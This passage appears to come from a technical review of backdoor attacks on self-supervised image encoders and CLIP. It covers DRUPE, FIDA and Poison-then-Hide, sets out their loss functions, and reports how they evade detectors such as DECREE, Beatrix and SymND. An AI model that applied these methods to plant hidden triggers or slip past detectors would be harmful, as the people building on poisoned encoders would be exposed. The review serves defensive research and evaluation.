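DECREE also does not need the encoder's original training images, although *BackdoorIDS* criticises it for relying on them. Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with STL10 images and could still separate clean encoders from backdoored ones. When they used CIFAR-10 images, 50 gave about the same result as 1,000.

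The near-perfect score partly reflects which encoders Feng and colleagues included. They kept encoders attacked with BadEncoder only if the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. For the caption attack, they kept encoders with a high score on Carlini and Terzis's measure of how tightly triggered images cluster, the same property DECREE tests for.

Results were worse for attacks outside this selection. DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, whose pattern size was about 8%, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose pattern sizes were both about 23%. Feng and colleagues attribute the first miss to the attack's low success rate and the second to a trigger that spreads across the whole image. In the later Noisy Alignment experiments, DECREE did little better than guessing on ImageNet-100, even against BadEncoder.

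### Why simply pushing triggered images apart weakens the attack

An attacker who knows about DECREE can penalise similarity between triggered images. Feng and colleagues added such a penalty to BadEncoder and varied its weight α:

| Weight α | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Pattern size found by DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 14.0% |
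| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 27.6% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that it is hard to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate, but the table does not rule out an attack that does both. The pattern size passes 10% somewhere between α = 0.5 and α = 1, where the success rate might still be above 80%, and they did not test any values in between.

The geometry of embeddings explains the trade-off. Scale the triggered embeddings v_i to length 1, let v̄ be their average, and let r be the reference image's embedding, also of length 1. If c is the average similarity between the triggered images and the reference, then

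$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_i \cdot v_j \;=\; \lVert \bar v \rVert^2 \;\ge\; (\bar v \cdot r)^2 \;=\; c^2$$

If triggered images have an average similarity of 0.95 to a single reference image, their average similarity to one another must be at least 0.90. To lower this to 0.39, the attacker would have to reduce the average similarity to the reference to 0.62 or less. An attacker can avoid this limit by using several dissimilar reference images.

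### Beatrix: flagging unusual embeddings

Beatrix inspects individual images instead of the encoder as a whole, looking for those that produce unusual combinations of features inside the model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed it in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* for classifiers whose triggers change from image to image, because a search for one fixed pattern misses such triggers.

For each image, Beatrix takes the features v that the network computes, with one row per feature channel, and multiplies every channel by every other:

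$$G^{(p)} = \left(v^p\, (v^p)^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

The powers apply to each entry separately. If p = 1 and two channels hold the single values 2 and 3, the entries are 4, 6 and 9. The 6 measures how strongly the two features occur together, so it can reveal an odd combination even when each feature looks normal by itself. Higher values of p give more weight to strong features. Ma and colleagues found that values of p up to 4 were enough.

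The defender then computes the same entries for a set of clean images. For each entry, Beatrix finds the median and the typical deviation from it, and accepts values within ten typical deviations of the median. For example, if the median is 6 and the typical deviation is 0.2, the accepted range is 4 to 8. An image with a value of 12 gets a score of (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5 for that entry. Beatrix averages these scores over all entries and flags the image if its average is higher than that of almost all clean images.

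Ma and colleagues applied Beatrix to the embeddings from two encoders that Jia and colleagues had backdoored and released, where the user's task was classifying traffic signs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered images with Google's ImageNet encoder and all of them with CLIP.

Tao and colleagues found similar results on smaller encoders. With a CIFAR-10 encoder, Beatrix caught 987 of 1,000 triggered images and wrongly flagged 48 of 1,000 clean ones, for an accuracy of 96.95%. Against Carlini and Terzis's attack, its accuracy was 90.4%.

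Unlike DECREE, Beatrix cannot tell a user whether to trust an encoder before using it. It has to run on every incoming image.

### DRUPE: spreading triggered images among clean ones

Tao and colleagues designed DRUPE to hide both signs. Like BadEncoder, it starts from a clean encoder, a patch trigger, unlabelled shadow images and a few reference images, three by default. The attacker first crops and recolours each reference image to make about 50 variations, which roughly represent the range of images in the target class. The attacker then trains the encoder to minimise

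$$L = \lambda\,\frac{d}{\sigma} \;-\; L_{\text{approx}} \;+\; L_{\text{ref}} \;+\; \alpha\,L_{\text{poi}} \;-\; L_{\text{asr}} \;-\; L_{\text{func}}$$

where the weights λ and α adjust during training. The terms have the following roles:

- d/σ is the relative distance between triggered and clean images. If the attacker minimised d alone, the encoder could lower it by squeezing all its embeddings together, which would make it less useful. Dividing by the spread of the clean embeddings removes that incentive.
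- L_approx and L_func are the similarities that BadEncoder's L₁ and L₂ also use to hold reference images and clean images in place. L_approx covers the whole enlarged reference set.
- L_ref is the similarity between variations of different reference images. Lowering it keeps the references apart.
- L_poi is the similarity between triggered images. Lowering it spreads them out.
- L_asr is the similarity between each triggered image and the nearest image in the enlarged reference set. Raising it creates the backdoor.

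BadEncoder pulls each triggered image towards every reference image, which also tends to pull the references together. DRUPE uses only the nearest reference, so a triggered image has to resemble just one of about 150. This lets the attacker spread triggered images over a wider area without moving them out of the target class.

### What DRUPE hides from each detector

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and with two attacks on supervised classifiers, WB and AdvEmbed, which they adapted to encoders. Both adapted attacks reduce the distance between triggered and clean images but do not spread the triggered images out. The similarity, distance and success figures are averages over nine combinations of encoder and task, except for AdvEmbed, which they tested on one. The detection figures are for CIFAR-10 encoders, and guessing would give 50%.

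| Attack | Similarity between triggered images | Relative distance from clean images | Attack success rate | Beatrix accuracy | DECREE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.96 | 12.27 | 99.01% | 96.95% | 100% |
| WB | 0.96 | 2.17 | 95.44% | 53.20% | 100% |
| AdvEmbed | 0.98 | 2.67 | 94.88% | 47.40% | 100% |
| DRUPE | 0.39 | 0.77 | 97.65% | 51.65% | 50% |

The two adapted attacks show that the detectors rely on different signs. Reducing the distance was enough to evade Beatrix, but DECREE still detected every encoder because the triggered images remained concentrated. DRUPE also spread those images out, and DECREE missed all ten DRUPE encoders.

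DRUPE's attack success rate was 1.4 percentage points below BadEncoder's, and its clean accuracy averaged 80.5%, compared with 81.3% for BadEncoder. These figures are for frozen encoders. Success fell to 48.6% in a test where the user retrained the whole network. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the backdoor in a classifier built on a DRUPE encoder, giving it an anomaly index of 1.84.

The attack still depends on the choice of reference images. Its success rate was 99.2% with three typical examples of the target class, but 68.2% with three unusual ones. It also needs a reasonable number of shadow images. The success rate was 97.2% when the shadow dataset was 20% of the encoder's training set and 84.6% when it was 5%.

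To test the terms that spread the triggered images, Tao and colleagues replaced them with BadEncoder's losses and kept the distance term. Similarity between triggered images returned to at least 0.98, and DECREE could detect the encoders again. Their test of the distance term is less useful, because the version labelled as lacking it has exactly the same results as BadEncoder and so lacks the spreading terms too. The experiments therefore don't show whether spreading the images is enough to defeat Beatrix without the distance term.

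Most of the evidence comes from SimCLR and ResNet encoders, which the paper's reviewers described as somewhat dated. In one test with a newer training method and a vision transformer, DRUPE's success rate was 84.0%, and neither detector worked. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, DRUPE's success rate was 91.4%, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder, and DECREE again missed the backdoor.

### Whether an informed defender would also fail

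DRUPE must still place the embeddings of triggered images near those of the reference images. If a defender ran DECREE on images whose embeddings all move towards the same reference when triggered, the search might find a small pattern. Tao and colleagues argue that a defender is very unlikely to obtain such a set of images.

They assume that the attacker used k reference images, that equal numbers of the defender's n pictures belong to each reference, and that DECREE needs m pictures belonging to the same one. The chance that m randomly drawn pictures qualify is

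$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{m-1}\frac{n/k - i}{n - i} \;\approx\; \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{m-1}$$

The first picture can belong to any of the k references, and each later one has roughly a 1/k chance of belonging to the same one. With three references and 15 pictures, the probability that all the pictures belong to the same reference is roughly (1/3)¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 million.

This calculation applies only to a defender who draws one sample at random and needs every picture in it to match. Suitable pictures are common, since with three references, any 43 pictures must include at least 15 that share a reference. The defender's main problem is working out which pictures share a reference, and whether they succeed depends on their method rather than on luck.

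Tao and colleagues' own experiment also shows that a perfect match is unnecessary. They built samples in which a chosen share of the pictures belonged to the same reference, then ran DECREE on ten clean and ten DRUPE encoders:

| Share of pictures with the same reference | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
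| 60% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 60% |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 95% |

If 12 matching pictures out of 15 were enough, a random sample would be suitable about 1 time in 1,170, some 4,000 times more often than the original estimate of 2 in 10 million. The chance would be much smaller for larger samples. Random sampling is therefore still a poor strategy, but the original estimate is based on a much stricter match than the defender needs.

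The experiment also suggests that DRUPE's triggered images form several groups rather than spreading evenly. The average similarity of 0.39 is consistent with this. If triggered images were split evenly among three unrelated references and each matched its reference exactly, the average would be one third, even though each group would be as concentrated as the triggered images in BadEncoder.

Tao and colleagues tried several ways to use their knowledge of the attack to detect it. They sorted clean pictures into three clusters and ran DECREE on each, which gave 60% accuracy. They also measured how clearly clean pictures clustered, but the scores were almost the same for clean and backdoored encoders (0.108 and 0.112). A version of DECREE that measured straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity did no better than guessing.

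None of these tests used a search that allows for several groups. A defender could search for a small pattern that moves each picture close to any one of three centres, adjusting the centres during the search, without sorting the pictures first. This search might also find small patterns in clean encoders, so it would need testing on both clean and backdoored encoders.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), an independent study, had some success by scanning the downstream classifier instead. It tested five GTSRB classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, five times each. MMBD, an existing detector that looks for a class the classifier can favour with unusual confidence, detected the backdoor in 4% of tests. A version that discounts each class's ordinary features detected it in 60%. The tests included no clean classifiers, so they give no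 false-alarm rate, but they show that DRUPE does not evade every detector.

### Avoiding a small patch

An attacker can also evade DECREE by using a trigger that varies slightly from image to image and affects the whole image. DECREE's search represents such a trigger poorly because it looks for a single pattern that covers a small area and uses that pattern for all images.

DSBA uses such a trigger. Wang, Hasan and colleagues report that the smallest pattern DECREE found in DSBA's encoders always covered more than 10% of the image, and covered 24% in one case with STL10 as the user's task. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 for every classifier, and Beatrix's accuracy was below 50%. Because DSBA also tries to match the distribution of clean embeddings, we can't tell from these results whether DECREE failed because of the trigger or the spread of the embeddings.

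*IPBA* (2025) reports a similar result for an attack by one of several participants jointly training an encoder. DECREE produced patterns larger than 10% for all its triggers.

An encoder with a pattern size above 10% may still look different from a clean one. The 10% threshold worked well for Feng and colleagues' patch attacks, but they noted that a slightly higher one would have caught more of the caption attacks. A fair test would also report pattern sizes for matching clean encoders, to show whether any threshold separates the two groups.

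### FIDA: making triggered images unstable

A third group of detectors changes the input and checks how the model's output responds. STRIP overlays other images on the input and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. SymND, designed for face encoders, adds noise. With an ordinary backdoor, the output for a triggered image is unusually stable, because the trigger moves the embedding to the same place even when the rest of the image changes.

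Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, trained a face encoder to behave in the opposite way. Their attack uses facial features as triggers, such as darkened eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard. It combines losses much like BadEncoder's with a fourth:

$$L_3 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(T(x)+\Delta),\; f'(T(x))\big)$$

T(x) is a face with the trigger and Δ is random noise. Because training minimises this similarity, adding noise to a triggered face should change its embedding sharply. The main attack loss still maps the triggered face to the target class when no noise is added.

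The table compares the attack with and without the fourth loss, using the eyebrow trigger and an encoder trained on photographs from Wikipedia and IMDb. The last column in each pair is the success rate after SymND has filtered out suspicious images.

| User's task | Without the loss | Without the loss, after SymND | FIDA | FIDA, after SymND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 99.65% | 1.20% | 99.82% | 99.82% |
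| Emotion | 97.84% | 1.30% | 99.10% | 99.10% |
| Age | 99.82% | 2.80% | 99.87% | 99.87% |

The loss had almost no effect on the attack when no defense was used, but it made SymND useless against it. FIDA also evaded STRIP. This is strong evidence that an attacker can remove the stability these detectors rely on.

However, the instability could reveal the attack. Chen, Yin and colleagues explain that their loss weakens the usual sign of a backdoor but does not make triggered images behave like normal ones. A detector that measured embeddings directly might flag images whose embeddings change too much as well as those whose embeddings change too little.

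A user could also add noise to every picture before classifying it. If the loss works as intended, this should move triggered faces away from the target class. Chen, Yin and colleagues did not test this defense with the noise used in training. They found that two other kinds of noise had little effect on the attack, while strong blur and JPEG compression substantially reduced its success.

Results with other detectors were mixed:

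- DECREE found a pattern covering 11% of the image, so it narrowly missed the encoder. This was the result for a single encoder, and a slightly higher threshold would have caught it.
- DeDe caught 99.98% of triggered images at its standard threshold, but it also flagged 95.72% of clean ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, it caught 30.6%.
- BARBIE, which inspects a model's weights, flagged every FIDA encoder but also more than half of the clean encoders.

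DeDe partly separated the two groups of images, with an AUC of 0.82, so FIDA did not hide every difference between them. But DeDe made too many errors to be useful.

Chen, Yin and colleagues conclude that stability alone may be insufficient, and they suggest combining several kinds of evidence. The results for Beatrix and DECREE support this, since WB and AdvEmbed evaded Beatrix but not DECREE. A defender who used both detectors would have caught both attacks.

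Combining detectors makes the attacker's task harder but does not guarantee detection. DRUPE defeated both Beatrix and DECREE, and the DSBA paper reports that DSBA also defeated STRIP. Evading detection may still reduce clean accuracy. When Chen, Yin and colleagues ran DRUPE on their face encoder, clean accuracy on the race task was 65.6%, compared with 76.3% for the clean encoder. Several newer detectors look for other signs, including *DEFUSE* (2026), which uses a generative image model.

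## When a linear probe inherits the backdoor

A linear probe inherits a backdoor when three conditions hold:

- The user's task includes the target class.
- The probe assigns the attacker's chosen region of embedding space to that class. In a weight-editing attack, this is the area around the reference images. In a data-poisoning attack, it is usually the area where the encoder places clean pictures of the poisoned class.
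- Triggered images land inside that region.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same goal from the attacker's side, which is to make any image with the trigger land in the target class's cluster of embeddings. The probe learns to label that cluster "truck" from clean, correctly labelled pictures, so the user never has to meet the attacker or see the trigger.

An attack can fail at any of the three. Two of BadEncoder's three truck photographs failed at the second because the classifier did not recognise them as trucks. The patch attack on MoCo v2 seems to fail mostly at the third.

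### How close a triggered image has to come

For a linear probe, the second and third conditions combine into a simple inequality. Let r be the embedding of a reference image and t the target class. Suppose that at r the score of t is at least m higher than the score of every other class c:

$$(w_t - w_c)\cdot r + b_t - b_c \;\ge\; m$$

Now take a triggered image whose embedding v lies within distance ε of r. Its lead over class c is the reference's lead plus a correction for the move from r to v:

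$$(w_t - w_c)\cdot v + b_t - b_c \;\ge\; m + (w_t - w_c)\cdot (v - r) \;\ge\; m - \varepsilon\,\lVert w_t - w_c\rVert$$

The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors can never be more negative than minus the product of their lengths. The triggered image therefore gets the target class whenever

$$\varepsilon \cdot \max_{c \ne t} \lVert w_t - w_c\rVert \;<\; m$$

In geometric terms, the triggered image has to be closer to the reference than the reference is to the nearest class boundary. Doubling all the probe's weights and constants doesn't affect whether this holds, since both sides of the inequality double.

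Papers on these attacks usually report cosine similarity instead of distance. For two embeddings of length 1, the conversion is

$$\lVert v - r\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(v, r)}$$

A cosine of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.14, and a cosine of 0.85 gives 0.55. Suppose the largest difference between weight vectors is 5 and the margin m is 1. At a cosine of 0.99, the move can reduce the target class's lead by at most 0.71, so the image is certain to get the target class. At 0.85, it could reduce the lead by up to 2.74, so the inequality no longer guarantees that result. In this example, the guarantee requires a cosine above 0.98.

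An image that doesn't meet the condition for the guarantee may still get the target class. The inequality assumes the worst possible direction, and most directions reduce the lead far less. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a move of 0.55 in a random direction would typically change the lead by only about 0.12. But the leftover part of a triggered embedding is not random. If it comes from the panda in the picture, it points towards "panda", a direction the probe has been trained to respond to.

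Real embeddings also differ in length, which cosine similarity ignores, and BadEncoder's triggered embeddings can be unusually long. An embedding that points in the same direction as the reference but is twice as long has a cosine similarity of 1 and may still be far from it. The extra length doesn't harm the attack if the constants b are equal for all classes, because doubling the length doubles the target class's lead, but it can change the predicted class if the constants differ. If a user rescales every embedding to length 1 before training the probe, cosine similarity alone determines how close two embeddings are.

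Jia and colleagues used classifiers with two hidden layers, so the formula does not apply directly. The same reasoning works if the difference between weight vectors is replaced by the fastest rate at which one class's lead over another can change as the embedding moves.

### More labels can strengthen the backdoor

A user might try to weaken the backdoor by training the probe with more clean, carefully checked labels. To test their patch attack, Saha and colleagues trained probes with 1% and 10% of the ImageNet-100 labels, about 13 and 130 pictures per class. The table gives the average number of patched pictures that the probe wrongly put in the target class.

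| Training method | Poisoned encoder, 1% of labels | Poisoned encoder, 10% | Clean encoder, 1% | Clean encoder, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 606 | 23 | 19 |
| BYOL | 1,442 | 1,872 | 15 | 17 |
| MSF | 830 | 1,491 | 13 | 14 |
| Jigsaw | 58 | 46 | 47 | 48 |
| RotNet | 63 | 32 | 49 | 35 |

When the linear probes were trained with 10% of the labels, the attack's success rate reached 12.2% for MoCo v2, 37.8% for BYOL and 30.1% for MSF. The probes' accuracy on clean images with the poisoned encoders also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points.

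Extra labels hardly changed false positives on the clean encoders, so the rise on the poisoned encoders does not come from better probes being easier to fool with a patch. False positives fell on the poisoned Jigsaw and RotNet encoders, where the attack had barely worked.

The averages make the effect look more consistent than it was. Of the 30 runs with the three view-matching methods, 23 had more false positives with 10% of the labels and seven had fewer. Much of the rise for MoCo v2 came from the Rottweiler class, where false positives went from 458 to 1,310. Without that class, the average rose only from 461 to 528. For MSF, the "goose" class went from 607 to 3,379, which was about two fifths of the total increase.

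Li and colleagues found the same tendency with CTRL. The attack's success rate rose and varied less between runs when the user had more labelled images per class. Their explanation is that CTRL has already mixed triggered images with the target class in embedding space, so more labels make the classifier more likely to attach the target label to that mixture.

A one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose the encoder places cat images around 0, truck images around 1, and cat images with the trigger at 0.6. The best boundary between clean cats and trucks is 0.5. A probe trained on a handful of images might put the boundary anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so in some runs it classifies the triggered cats as trucks, and in others it happens to classify them correctly. With more labeled images, the boundary settles near 0.5, and the probe classifies the triggered cats as trucks every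 time.

If the encoder had placed the triggered cats at 0.4, the same extra labels would have protected the user. This may be why the figure fell in seven runs, such as BYOL with "ambulance" (from 916 to 429), though nobody seems to have checked where the triggered embeddings lay in those runs. A better probe follows the encoder more closely, including whatever the encoder has learned about the trigger. The clean data contains no triggered cats labelled "cat", so the probe can't learn a correction from it.

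### One encoder and several users

Because the backdoor is in the encoder, one attack can reach several unrelated users. BadEncoder's losses extend easily to this case. The attacker lists pairs of a task and a target class, and gives each pair its own trigger and reference images. The loss that creates the backdoor then sums over all the pairs.

Jia and colleagues attacked three tasks at once through one CIFAR-10 encoder. The triggers were a white square in the lower right corner, a green one in the upper left and a purple one in the centre.

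| User's task | Clean accuracy, original → edited encoder | Success rate, one task attacked | Success rate, all three attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 81.8% → 83.0% | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| SVHN | 58.5% → 69.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| STL10 | 76.1% → 75.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Sharing the encoder lowered the attack success rate by about five points on traffic signs and didn't lower it on the other two tasks. The baselines for the coloured squares are missing. This matters most for SVHN, where a square in the middle of a house number covers part of the digit, and even the white corner square had a baseline of 37.5%.

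The attacker can also target several classes in one task, using a different trigger for each, and then choose the wrong class at test time by choosing the trigger. With separate triggers for "airplane", "horse" and "truck" in STL10, the attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.9% and 100%, and clean accuracy was 75.6%.

Users whose tasks the attacker did not target also get the edited encoder, and their classifiers' accuracy does not reveal the backdoor. When Jia and colleagues edited an encoder to attack only GTSRB, an STL10 classifier built on it was 75.9% accurate, compared with 76.1% for one built on the clean encoder. They did not measure the trigger's effect on untargeted tasks, but a classifier for such a task would probably put nearly all triggered images in one class.

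### What the attacker has to guess about the task

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) states the aim more ambitiously, as a backdoor that any classifier built on the encoder will inherit. The paper first writes this as an optimisation over the user's classifier and data, but an attacker who has neither cannot solve it. It therefore uses an objective much like BadEncoder's, making triggered images and target-class images indistinguishable in embedding space.

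This way, the attacker doesn't need the user's data, but still has to guess a class that the user will want to recognize. An encoder that encodes every triggered picture like a stop sign can't make a skin disease classifier output "stop sign", because that classifier has no such label. "Any classifier" therefore means any classifier with the target class among its labels.

*Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that activates only when the user retrains the encoder. The attacker anticipates the family of tasks and the meaning of the target class, and collects a small dataset to match. The user's images can come from a different dataset within that family, as long as the target class means the same thing. The paper does not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks.

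### When the target class is missing

A trigger can still lower a classifier's accuracy when the task doesn't include the target class, but the attacker can no longer control which class the classifier predicts. Li and colleagues tested this with CTRL by training encoders on one dataset and classifiers on another. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on a SimCLR encoder that was poisoned during training on CIFAR-100 had an accuracy of 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones.

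Accuracy alone does not reveal where the triggered pictures went. Suppose the trigger sends a share q of them to one class and leaves the rest alone. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a tenth of the redirected pictures would be correct by chance:

$$0.1\,q + 0.557\,(1-q) = 0.205$$

This gives q ≈ 0.77. q would be the same if the trigger had scattered 77% of the pictures at random over all ten classes. In the first case, an attacker who could find out which class it was could still use the backdoor, whereas random scattering would only cause errors that the attacker couldn't direct.

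Li and colleagues report that when the target class was "truck" in the encoder's training data and the user's task had no such class, the classifier tended to label triggered pictures as buses, pickup trucks or trains. This resembles the patch attack on the full ImageNet, where pictures meant to be classified as Rottweilers were often classified as other dogs. An attacker may therefore be able to get a class similar to the one they wanted, although Li and colleagues give no success rate for this.

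The comparison also lacks a clean-encoder baseline. Both accuracies come from the poisoned encoder, and a frequency pattern might confuse a weak classifier even without a backdoor. Testing triggered pictures on a clean CIFAR-100 encoder would show how much of the 35-point drop comes from the poisoning.

### Whether data poisoning needs the user's own dataset

Tao and colleagues, who designed DRUPE, argue that the patch attack and CTRL require the user's dataset to be the same as the encoder's training data. They call this a much stronger assumption than their own.

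This fairly describes how Saha and colleagues and Li and colleagues first measured targeted success, but neither attack requires it. In the CorruptEncoder paper's four-task comparison, Li and colleagues' attack, CTRL, succeeded 18% to 35% of the time on the three tasks that used other datasets. Saha and colleagues' patch attack did better on one of those tasks than on the classes the encoder was pre-trained on.

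These attacks need pictures of the target class, with the trigger on them, in the encoder's training data. DRUPE also needs pictures of the target class, though only about three, and it needs control of the weights.

Tao and colleagues also describe the older attacks as weak, citing success rates from Li and colleagues of 1.0% for the patch and 20.4% for CTRL. The 1.0% appears to come from the wrong row of Li and colleagues' table, where it is PoisonedEncoder's result on ImageNet-100 with SimCLR and the patch scored 10.2%. The 20.4% is correct, but it is the lowest of CTRL's nine results.

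The objection is stronger as a caution about interpreting the results. Training a probe on the classes in the encoder's pretraining data favors the attacker, because the encoder already groups images by those classes. For example, Noisy Alignment's success rate with MoCo v2 roughly halved when the reference images and the user's task came from CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet-100.

Weight-editing attacks have the better record here. DRUPE succeeded between 96.1% and 99.5% of the time on nine pairs of training set and task, each using two different datasets. Some pairs are easier because CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes. But DRUPE also succeeded at least 96% of the time on traffic signs and house numbers, which are quite different from both.

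### A 2026 test on five tasks

*BadCLIP++* contains one of the broadest recent comparisons. The researchers applied thirteen attacks to OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using "banana" as the main target, and trained linear probes for five datasets. The data-poisoning attacks altered 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs. The table shows the attacks that worked best in zero-shot classification, along with BadEncoder.

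| Attack | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Linear probe, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.00% | 0.19% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 0.01% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| TrojVQA | 98.25% | 1.07% |
| INACTIVE | 92.35% | 0.35% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% |

Eleven of the thirteen attacks scored below 2% on the linear probe, though seven of those eleven scored at least 88% in zero-shot classification. So an encoder that is almost completely compromised for a user doing zero-shot classification can be nearly harmless for someone who trains a linear probe on the same thousand classes.

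For the attacks that rely on captions, the likely reason is that a triggered picture can be close to the word without being close to the photographs, as suggested for Rottweilers in the CorruptEncoder experiments. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first measures whether the picture fits the sentence about bananas or the one about trucks, and the second measures a visual feature that the sentences don't describe. Photographs of bananas lie at (0.2, 1) and photographs of trucks at (−0.2, −1). The attack moves a triggered truck to (0.6, −1). Zero-shot classification uses only the first number, so it labels the picture "banana", while a probe trained on the photographs relies mostly on the second and labels it "truck".

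This fits the success of BadCLIP, whose trigger targets both the word and the photographs. A shortage of training pairs probably explains the gap for Rottweilers, but that explanation is less convincing for bananas, which must have been common in CLIP's training data.

The explanation does not cover BadEncoder, which already uses a photograph as its target. Jia and colleagues reported 99.8% attack success on STL10 with CLIP and a trained classifier, so the 1.38% in the new test is surprising. The new test uses a linear probe and has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so a triggered image's embedding can differ much less from the reference image's and still fall in the target class. The researchers who ran the new test may also have adapted the attack in a way that weakened it. Until someone runs both set-ups side by side, the low score is poor evidence that probes are safe from BadEncoder.

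For tasks without the target class, the researchers used substitute measures, and these need care:

- On CIFAR-100, which has no bananas, they counted pictures assigned to a related group of classes. BadCLIP++ scored 86.6% and BadCLIP 47.7%, while every other attack stayed below 5%. If the group is CIFAR-100's fruit and vegetables, which make up 5% of the pictures, this is good evidence that a backdoor can carry over to related classes.
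- On Oxford-IIIT Pets, where the stand-in was apparently "dog", all thirteen attacks scored between 55% and 73%. But 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are dogs, so a clean classifier that ignored the trigger would score about 68% if any breed of dog counts.
- On SVHN, they measured how many triggered pictures ended up as the same digit. BadCLIP++ scored 76.9%, but VLTrojan scored 72.2%, even though it had barely worked in zero-shot classification (2.7%). A patch that hides part of a digit may push a weak classifier towards one answer without any backdoor.

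The table has no clean-encoder baseline for any of these measures, so only the CIFAR-100 result clearly separates the stronger attacks from the rest.

The failures look less general in a second set of probes, on other image-text models. Ten of the older attacks scored at most 0.1% on a CLIP vision transformer, but the same ten scored between 15% and 57% on ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, which combine images and text in different ways. BadCLIP++ scored 98.7% on the CLIP transformer and 77% to 86% on the other three.

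## Full fine-tuning, vision-language models and other uses of the encoder

A user who trains a linear probe leaves the attacker's encoder weights unchanged. Other users train those weights further, or attach something other than a classifier, such as a language model that describes the image. The backdoor then works only if no later step overwrites the link between the trigger and the attacker's target.

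### DRUPE after end-to-end training

In end-to-end training, also called full fine-tuning, the user trains the encoder and the new classifier together on labelled images. When Tao and colleagues did this with a DRUPE encoder, the attack success rate fell from 96.72% with a frozen encoder to 48.55%, while clean accuracy rose from 74.43% to 76.18%. The frozen-encoder figures match those for a CIFAR-10 encoder with STL10 as the user's task, so the test probably used that pair.

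Much of the backdoor survived full fine-tuning, since 48.55% of triggered pictures still landed in the target class. Tao and colleagues call the drop in attack success reasonable because full fine-tuning resembles training a new model from scratch. But a model trained from scratch on clean pictures would have no backdoor, and only about 10% of triggered pictures would land in the target class by chance.

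The size of the user's dataset probably matters. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, and a user with far more would usually train for more steps and change the weights more, which might erase more of the backdoor. The test covered only one encoder and one task, so it cannot show how quickly the backdoor fades.

Tao and colleagues also argue that most users train only the last layers, since few have the resources to retrain a large encoder, and that zero-shot classification involves no further training. This argument is fair for encoders with billions of parameters but weaker for small ones. *Poison-then-Hide* describes full fine-tuning as still common for moderate-size encoders and in specialised fields.

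### Why clean pictures may not erase a trigger

A common explanation for the drop is that the encoder forgets the trigger because the user's pictures never contain it. A single linear layer shows why this is incomplete. Let W be the layer's weights, h_i its input for the user's picture i, and g_i the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. With learning rate η, one training step changes the weights by

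$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i\, h_i^{\top}$$

Suppose the trigger adds a fixed vector e to the layer's input. Its effect on the output is We, and the training step changes that effect by

$$\Delta W\, e = -\eta \sum_i g_i\,(h_i \cdot e)$$

If every picture's input is at right angles to e, all the products are zero and the trigger's effect does not change. The effect weakens when ordinary pictures share some features with the trigger, or when changes in earlier layers alter e. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also weakens it. Ordinary pictures and the trigger are likely to share features, since CTRL's backdoor became effective in the same late layers that improved ordinary classification.

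*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* describes an attack called TransTroj that exploits this overlap. The attacker first adjusts the trigger on the clean encoder until triggered pictures resemble up to ten reference images in embedding space, and then edits the weights. In the formula, h_i · e is now largest for the user's pictures of the target class. Training on those pictures with their correct labels pushes the output towards the target class, which can renew the link between the trigger and that class.

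The paper reports nearly 100% attack success on most of six tasks after full fine-tuning, and rates BadEncoder and CorruptEncoder as not durable. However, if a clean encoder already represents the trigger as similar to the target class, part of the attack's success may come from that similarity rather than from the edited weights.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide*, from November 2026, contains the broadest recent measurements of full fine-tuning. Its own attack has three stages:

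1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder on data like the user's. They then search for faint noise, at most 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, that sends pictures to the target class in those copies but not in the original.
2. The attacker trains the encoder on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, using labelled pictures.
3. The attacker trains it again to suppress the target class on triggered pictures, so that the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder.

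The table compares this attack with three older attacks aimed at users who fine-tune the encoder. The encoders were trained on ImageNet, and the user's task was to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, where random guessing would be about 2% accurate.

| Attack | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | CLIP, before | CLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
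| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.0% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 60.4% |

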